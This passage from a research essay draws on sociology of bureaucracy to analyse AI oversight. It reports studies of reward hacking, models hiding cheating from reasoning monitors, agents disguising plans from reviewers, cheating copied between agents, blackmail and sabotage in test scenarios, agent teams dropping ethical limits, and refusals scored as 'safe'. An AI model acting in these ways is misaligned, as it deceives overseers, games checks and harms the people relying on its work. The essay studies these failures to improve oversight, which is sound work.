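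Varied training may be one such condition, because learning what the grader rewards can help an AI in every task, unlike a trick that works in only one. *Physics of RL* presents a simplified mathematical model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. If real training works this way, a developer who answered every failure with a new kind of graded task would make reward-seeking more likely. But this remains a hypothesis, and new tasks could also correct more faults than they introduce.

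Researchers could settle some of these questions by measurement. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training setups. Such calculations could help researchers estimate the loop gain of a safety check.

### Teams of agents

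Companies increasingly use models as agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one, and they combine agents with different roles into teams. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that such teams were less aligned than single agents in 12 tasks, although team members might be expected to catch one another's misconduct.

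In ten of the tasks, an imaginary consultancy had to write a business proposal. Its managers, specialists and interns were agents who emailed one another. The researchers based these tasks on large enforcement cases brought by American federal agencies. In one, a regional bank wanted a bigger market presence and better profit margins, goals that the lender Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory loans. The other two tasks went to a software team. In one, the team had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

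The teams scored higher than a single agent on business goals but lower on ethics, by which Shen and colleagues mean adherence to the developer's published principles. The table shows two of the consulting tasks, with ethics scores from 1 to 7.

| Task | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the use of a social media service | 6.53 | 3.41 |
| Increase sales of a painkiller | 5.16 | 3.42 |

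Shen and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the division of labor. An agent with a narrow piece of the problem tended to drop the ethical limits on the whole task, and agents that kept to those limits failed to correct the others. If an agent refused to take part, the other agents stopped emailing it and passed their work to agents that would cooperate. The agent that wrote the final proposal was then less likely to receive any objections.

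This resembles the goal divergence Selznick found at the TVA, but the cause is different. The departments he studied had staff and budgets to defend, while these agents had only a role described in a few lines of text. Dearborn and Simon's idea that specialists see only their own part of a problem fits these agents better than it fits managers.

Shen and colleagues found that some simple forms of added review did not close the gap. A company that saw this might add another reviewing agent with its own narrow role, which would divide the work further and reproduce Selznick's loop in software. But their findings do not establish the full loop, because a control that fails to solve a problem has not necessarily made it worse, and they did not study how companies respond.

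Refusals account for part of the gap, because a single agent that declined to write a proposal got a perfect ethics score. Across the consulting tasks, single agents led by 2.92 points with refusals included and by 2.27 without them. A developer who used such a score as a training reward would teach a model that refusing is the safest answer, much as an office teaches its clerks to send back any form they are unsure about.

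Shen and colleagues claim only that realistic cases of this kind exist. They built the software tasks so that no solution could satisfy both goals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also found the gap in a sample of 74, but their scores agreed only moderately with the AI grader's. The main results come from Claude Opus 4.1, which has had several successors, so the gap may be larger or smaller now.

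### Reviewers who stop reading

People who use AI agents often have to approve the agents' actions. Human oversight is one of the main protections in the European Union's AI Act, which expects overseers to notice anomalies, avoid trusting the system too much, and override it when necessary. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents makes people worse at it.

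Mitchell and colleagues build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 essay on the "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared in the rare emergency that the machine can't handle. Agents also make many requests for permission, and users who keep approving them stop paying attention. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, even experienced programmers took shortcuts, assuming that an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

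From here Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop:

1. A tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads well.
2. The developer counts the approval as a success and uses it in further training.
3. The training favors confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
4. Reviewers find less to make them stop and think, so their attention declines further.

This loop reinforces itself, but it is not yet a vicious circle of control, because quick approvals look like good results and so nobody adds oversight. The number of approvals can stay the same while the scrutiny behind them disappears, and the developer ends up like Crozier's bureaucratic organization, which does not hear about its errors.

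AI oversight could become a vicious circle if a company responds to a serious accident by requiring more approvals. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer has four hours a day to check an agent's 60 riskiest actions, or four minutes for each. Six of them contain an error, and she catches 90 percent of these errors on average. Another 60 actions go through without review and contain two more errors, so she and the company miss an average of 2.6 errors a day. After an accident, the company has her check all 120 actions in the same four hours, at two minutes each. If she now catches only half of the eight errors, four get through, and the company has a new reason to add approvals. If she catches 80 percent, only 1.6 get through. The extra checks reduce the number of missed errors only if she catches more than about two-thirds of them.

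Some of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose could start a similar circle. A company could plant known errors to see whether a reviewer catches them, record how long she spends on each decision, or track how often she disagrees with the agent. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the data to judge performance, and that people may aim for the measure instead of good review. The studies of airport officers and phone workers apply directly because the reviewer is a person. If she learns that any approval in under two minutes looks careless, she can open the plan, check her messages until two minutes have passed, and then approve it.

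Other remedies on their list reduce the reviewer's workload. Companies can ask for approval only where a decision needs human judgment, let the agent finish a unit of work so that a person can review it as a whole, rotate people between tasks, and remove output targets that penalize careful reviewers. In the example, going back to 60 actions would restore the reviewer's four minutes, although a manager might find this hard to justify right after an accident.

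The evidence for the loop is uneven. Research on automation has documented fatigue and excessive trust for decades, and early studies of AI agents suggest the same problems. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that judging a search result is much easier than following a long plan while an agent carries it out. They also argue that degraded approvals make later models harder to oversee, but they do not demonstrate it. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one on approvals from rested reviewers and one on those from tired reviewers, and having a fresh group look for errors in the work of both.

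### Companies, agencies and their paperwork

The organizations that build and regulate AI employ people with careers, deadlines and superiors, so the sociology of bureaucracy applies directly to them. A rule requiring AI developers to report serious incidents, for example, could set off the circle. Suppose an engineer who files a report has to spend a week answering questions, so she files only when she has no choice. The regulator later learns of a failure that nobody reported and widens the definition of an incident. The engineer then has to report dozens of trivial faults, which leaves her less time to test models.

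The same duty could just as well produce a balancing loop, in which other developers learn of a fault from a report and fix it before it harms anyone. Observers could not tell from a rising number of reports whether a balancing loop or a vicious circle had formed, just as they could not tell from a growing rulebook.

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) describes a different danger in government agencies that use AI. Peterson starts from the premise that an agency can't rely on a language model's decisions unless it can check them against the law. Canada, Britain, the Netherlands and the European Union have begun to require safeguards such as impact assessments, public registers, logs and review procedures. These make unlawful decisions easier to detect, but they also set a stable standard for what passes review, which people inside the government can learn.

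Peterson sets this out in a formal model with three stages. First, laws and long-term investments set the safeguards. Then agencies adopt AI under pressure to modernize. Finally, the system passes to a new executive who, with some probability, wants to undermine democratic checks. The law clearly permits some actions, clearly forbids others, and leaves the rest contested. The review procedure marks each action "pass" or "flag".

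Better records and more standardized checks at first deter open violations. After that, in the model, further reforms of the same kind can increase the danger, because they make it easier to find contested actions that pass the checks. An executive who wanted to turn a regulator against political opponents would once have had to persuade many officials to bend the rules and keep quiet about it. With an automated review, officials can revise a submission until it passes.

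The mechanism is close to the one Gouldner described at the gypsum plant, where a rule meant to secure effort also made clear to workers how little was acceptable. It conflicts with Crozier's emphasis on uncertainty as a source of power, because in Peterson's model the executive gains from a procedure that is too predictable.

In Peterson's result, a temporary push for automation can leave a lasting weakness, because later governments may find the system hard to undo. This is closer to a ratchet than to a vicious circle. It would become a vicious circle if each exposed abuse led lawmakers to standardize the checks further. The argument is deduced from assumptions and isn't based on an observed case.

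Evidence of box-ticking predates these systems. Peterson draws on studies of auditing, which found that demands for objectivity often produce procedures that are easy to verify on paper but reveal little about the quality of the work. Research on public services has likewise found managers meeting a target in ways that defeat its purpose. People working under AI regulations have similar incentives, so some box-ticking is likely. But studies of hospitals or schools can't settle how much of it occurs or whether regulators respond with more paperwork.

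### How much of each loop has evidence

| Possible loop | Do failures bring more oversight? | Does the oversight cause further failures? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow rules in training | Anthropic changed its training after the blackmail results | Argued in the constitution, and not directly tested by the midtraining experiment |
| Pleasing the grader | Argued | Graded training had a related effect in one o3 run, but not in Olmo 3 |
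| Teams of agents | Not studied | Simple review failed to close the gap, which is not the same as widening it |
| Human approval | Not part of the loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe | Good evidence of fatigue, but only an argument about later training |
| Compliance systems in government | Possible | Follows from Peterson's assumptions |

None of these studies traces a complete loop. Developers could test part of a loop, because they can keep copies of a model from different stages of training, as the o3 study shows. With those copies, they could remove a single control, repeat the training and see which failures disappeared.

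## How trained AI models differ from employees

A tax clerk who resents a new quota can slow down, complain to her union or look for another job. A language model that does the same work has no wages, pension or rival employer. Many of the links between control and failure in human bureaucracies depend on what employees stand to gain or lose, so a similar vicious circle in AI oversight would need other causes.

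The comparison between models and employees doesn't depend on whether models have feelings about control, which is an open question. A vicious circle requires only that conduct changes when control tightens, whatever the cause.

| Link in the human loop | What drives it in employees | Closest counterpart in a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Officials apply a rule where it fails | Discipline and fear of blame | A habit that training has made too general |
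| Units drift toward their own aims | Budgets, jobs and careers | Agents with narrow roles drop limits that apply to the whole task |
| Workers do the minimum | Low commitment or resentment | Training rewards whatever passes the check |
| Staff hide from surveillance | A wish for respect or freedom | Training against a monitor can produce concealment |
| Experts gain power from scarce knowledge | Better pay and status | None in the model, though its supplier may gain such power |
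| Colleagues influence one another | Loyalty and fear of exclusion | Agents copy one another's work |
| Superiors respond to failure with more control | Distance from the work and misread causes | The same, as long as the superiors are people |

### Can a developer change a model's aims directly?

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that training acts on an AI system's objectives "more directly" than organizations can act on their employees' objectives. Employees of a public agency have personal goals, such as promotion, political commitments and an easier day, which only partly match the agency's mission. Pay, discipline and supervision influence what employees do but can't ensure that they adopt the mission.

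Caputo describes American administrative law as an accumulation of procedures, with new requirements added after each failure of oversight. A recent revision of the limit on fine particles in the air took three years to change one number, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page preamble. Many such procedures exist because overseers cannot check what officials are really trying to do. If overseers could check this in a model, they would have less reason to add controls, and Caputo argues that they could drop some of the existing procedures.

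Caputo concedes that training is still unreliable. A model may exploit flaws in how a grader scores its work, which researchers call reward hacking. It may learn a goal its developers did not intend, or behave well in training while keeping other preferences.

Anthropic's effort to stop its models from blackmailing people in fictional dilemmas is a good test of the argument. Kutasov and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training, then measured how often each copy chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

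| Extra training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of turning down similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples that also reason about ethics | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, with 1/28 as much text as the larger set | About 1% |

Researchers can train the same model in several ways and compare the results, which no employer could do with a clerk. The most obvious method, showing the model many examples of good conduct, achieved little. Kutasov and colleagues got much better results when the examples included good reasons for that conduct, and they reduced misconduct by more than most training courses for employees would.

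A low score on the blackmail test can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios resembling the test and almost never chose blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test. Haiku 4.5 was also trained on similar scenarios, so its zero is weaker evidence of good behavior in other situations than the zeros of later models.

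A weaker version of Caputo's claim therefore holds. Developers can change a model's dispositions directly, but they cannot yet be sure which disposition a given kind of training will produce.

### No pay to defend, and a fresh start

Employees' incentives come largely from their contracts, while an AI agent's come from a reward function that its designers specify, as Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*. A model has no seniority to protect and, unlike the mechanics in the tobacco factories, gains nothing by keeping repair instructions secret, though its supplier might. Caputo warns that agencies may come to depend on a few companies, which could resist audits by appealing to trade secrets and make switching expensive. Crozier's zone of uncertainty would then still exist, but the supplier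 would control it.

*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* reports the closest experiment to a test of resentment, with 3,680 sessions using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent summarized a technical document for a manager. Half had their work accepted quickly, with clear feedback. The other half did adequate work but had to revise it five or six times, and the manager told them only that it still didn't fully meet the rubric. The researchers also varied the manager's tone, how the team shared its pay, and whether poor performers risked replacement. Afterward, the agents answered a political questionnaire.

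Repeated rejection made the agents more likely to question the system's legitimacy, by about 2 to 5 percent on a seven-point scale. The manager's tone and the distribution of pay made little difference. This resembles a worker's complaint about pointless tasks, but the researchers measured what agents wrote about society, not whether they worked less. Some agents also wrote as though they knew they were in a study. A vicious circle would also require these opinions to lead to poorer work.

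*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the motivation models reported for a task correlated strongly with their effort and performance, and that the wording of the prompt could raise or lower reported motivation. Prompts with negative external incentives raised it, whereas Gouldner's workers put in less effort when managers became stricter.

A developer can also start again, because each new conversation begins from the same trained model, whereas the workers at Gouldner's plant remembered the leniency they had lost. The exception is an agent that leaves notes for its successors. In a smaller follow-up to the overwork study, agents wrote such notes after their session. New agents were then given easy work, but those that read notes from the grinding sessions still expressed less faith in the system. Whoever manages the agents can read or delete the notes, though deleting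 them could also remove useful lessons.

### Failures that developers can reproduce

When a model sends a refund to the wrong person, a developer can look for the cause by giving it the same letter a thousand times, changing one sentence, and counting how often the mistake recurs. An employer cannot replay a clerk's mistake this way. Such tests make it easier to learn from errors, which Crozier's bureaucratic organizations could not do.

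In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used this advantage on ten failures that standard tests can measure, including deception, flattery and made-up claims. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods for small open models. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, training a model for about half an hour per attempt and building on one another's results. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen.

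According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the untrained model's score on deception and a perfect score. The best proposal from experienced human researchers closed 20 percent. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of many attempts. The study is therefore better evidence that repeated trials are cheap than that the agents had better ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

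AI agents are also cheap to monitor. Chen and colleagues used AI monitors to check all 1,601 of the agents' attempts for cheating. Caputo expects that agencies will similarly be able to audit every decision, but only if the cost of auditing grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. If it doesn't, Caputo admits, the proposed audits will be one more layer of procedure.

Replacing the supervisors with models might not remove the habit of adding control either. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which some models played employers and others played workers choosing how hard to work. The models favored enforceable incentive contracts over arrangements based on trust.

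These advantages apply to failures somebody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues note that a new or very rare failure has no test for the agents to improve on. Training on a single test also did not improve conduct more generally, so even a known failure needs several different measures.

### How training finds the gaps in a rule

A worker has to notice a loophole and decide to use it, but training can find one by trial and error. Suppose a flaw in a test lets one answer in 10,000 pass even though the work wasn't done. A clerk who handles 20 forms a day would come across the flaw about once every two years. A training run with a million attempts would hit it about 100 times, and each reward would make the same trick more likely.

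Agents can also search for loopholes on purpose. The monitors in Chen and colleagues' study caught cheating in 39 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would give it a better score. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. The prospect of a better score was enough to prompt the cheating, though nobody had given these agents a reason to dislike the rules.

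Something like evasion can arise in the same way. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect cheating on coding tasks by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, strongly trained models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. A developer who discovered this and added a second monitor to the reward might train the model to hide its cheating better, much as cameras at the airport led officers to find places out of view.

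Unlike an airport manager, an AI developer can use a monitor only to observe a model and leave the monitor's results out of the reward. This removes the direct pressure on the model to deceive the monitor, though Vaid also cites research in which models learned to conceal cheating when training penalized only their final actions.

Any lesson a model learns, good or bad, has a larger effect when the model is copied. If one of a hundred clerks processing refunds misunderstands an instruction, her mistakes affect about one percent of the refunds, and her colleagues' different decisions help expose them. A misunderstanding shared by a hundred copies of one model affects every refund of that kind, and comparing the copies doesn't reveal it. A correction reaches all the copies as quickly as the mistake did.

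Correcting one behavior can also change others, as happens when training on insecure code makes a model deceptive in other tasks. So when Chen and colleagues had agents work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they changed their procedure. They required the agents to address all ten failures together and rejected methods that made any of them significantly worse. In terms of the small model of supervision, they measured the harm a control does outside its target before adopting it.

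### Does writing about dangerous AI make AI more dangerous?

Managers who distrust their staff can make them less trustworthy, usually by giving them something to resent or hide. Distrust might instead affect a model through its training text, which includes novels about murderous computers and research papers on deceptive AI. A model trained on many such texts might act like the AIs they describe when someone addresses it as an AI.

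In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four models from scratch on different text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards. The basic training data was about 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of general web text, followed by 50 billion of longer or higher-quality material. One model was trained on this data unchanged, and another on a version filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on the unfiltered data plus invented documents, which made up about one percent of the total. For one of these models, the documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and for the other, they showed AI systems behaving well.

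The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering the AI a good and a bad option. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The bad option always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding a shutdown. The researchers based 2,671 questions on articles and similar sources, and wrote the invented documents about the same kinds of situation. They based the other 1,503 on textbooks and wrote no documents for them, to see whether any effect carried over to these questions.

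| Text the model read | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to make a model's choices worse, since removing it lowered the rate on both sets of questions. Adding more stories of bad conduct had a smaller effect, and only in situations like those the documents described. Stories of good conduct had by far the largest effect, which also appeared on the textbook questions. Many of these stories described an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it, so a document can discuss the danger openly and still help.

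Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same further training, using examples of good answers and comparisons between better and worse ones. When the models were also instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered version still made bad choices 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the version trained on stories of well-behaved AI. The version trained on extra stories of bad conduct also behaved better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for later training to correct. In other versions, which were given such stories only near the end of the first phase of training, the harm lasted.

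A vicious circle could form if a model misbehaved, people wrote about it, and the next model learned from what they wrote and misbehaved more. People would then write still more and add more controls. The study provides evidence for the middle step, that such text affects how models behave. It doesn't show that reports of real failures add enough of this text to matter, because the researchers decided how much to add. The models also only chose between two written options, and the cost of training limited the researchers to one run of each version.

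Developers have an easy way to weaken this loop. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. Few of the stories resembled the blackmail test, and many simply described difficult conversations. A manager who spoke well of the staff would be unlikely to see a comparable improvement within weeks.

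### How cheating spreads between agents

Employees learn from colleagues which rules matter. Newcomers to the phone factory in southern China soon learned the faster methods that everyone hid from managers. Vaid looked for a similar influence among 20,111 AI agents in 17 experiments, fixing the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

The agents solved programming problems in which one test contained a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. They were instructed not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test or report the problem, while a cheating agent might write a program that recognized the faulty test and returned the test's wrong answer.

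In teams, each agent could open a record of what its teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record marked programs as accepted if they passed the tests and as rejected if they did not. The first experiments used a model called GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before anyone had submitted anything | 33% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
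| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |

Vaid traced the cheating in the first round to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system would accept programs that passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. This is close to Gouldner's point about rules, because the sentence was meant only to explain the procedure but also revealed the minimum needed to pass.

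The contrast between 94 and 4 percent probably exaggerates the influence of teammates, because some problems may lead to more cheating than others. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the records. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9 to 86 percent for the older GPT-4.1.

The agents may have taken the word "accepted" as permission, or they may have just found a working method in the record. Vaid's results suggest that both matter. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat reduced copying only from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record also cheated. A control that catches a cheat can therefore help spread it if others can still read the rejected work. Vaid did not test whether removing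 the rejected work would help.

Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the earlier cheat had passed, but 82 percent cheated when it showed that the cheat had been accepted.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid planted a single cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw records of six neighbors' work, and nothing in them was marked as accepted. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. After three more rounds, the share of cheaters was 30 percent where honest agents stayed silent and 12 percent where they posted warnings.

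The spread of cheating had limits that might not apply in a human peer group. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. Notes carried over political opinions in the overwork study but very little of the cheating in this experiment, so it is not yet clear when a fresh agent is enough to stop a behavior from persisting.

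Unlike Crozier's clerks and mechanics, agents cannot punish a colleague who breaks ranks. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than its OpenAI rival, so the ranking may depend on the task. Vaid's own experiments used only programming tasks with one faulty test each, and in most of the experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat.

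### Who decides what went wrong?

The last link in the vicious circle among employees depends on overseers, and the overseers of AI are still mostly people. They can misread a model's failure as easily as managers mistake a lack of maintenance for laziness.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible explanations for the blackmail: the safety training had accidentally rewarded it, it was a side effect of training for other skills, or the safety training had left a gap. Each called for a different response. The safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the blackmail occurred when the model could act by itself, for example by sending emails. The model's conduct also improved during later training, which counted against the first two explanations. The researchers concluded that a gap was mainly responsible, and that in unfamiliar situations the model had fallen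 back on what it had learned from stories about AI. A company that had settled on the first explanation might have spent months removing good training data.

Experiments can correct such a mistake only if someone notices it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that AI safety research includes many tasks whose results are hard to judge. If AI does more of this research, its findings could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other AI agents detect. Overseers would then trust a model more than they should, and might remove controls they still needed.

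The opposite mistake is to add controls that miss the cause. In Vaid's experiments, copying by GPT-4.1 fell from 86 to 44 percent when Vaid added a note to the record admitting the test was faulty. Correcting the test would have left the agents with nothing to gain by cheating. Someone who read only the totals might conclude instead that the agents were dishonest and needed closer checking.
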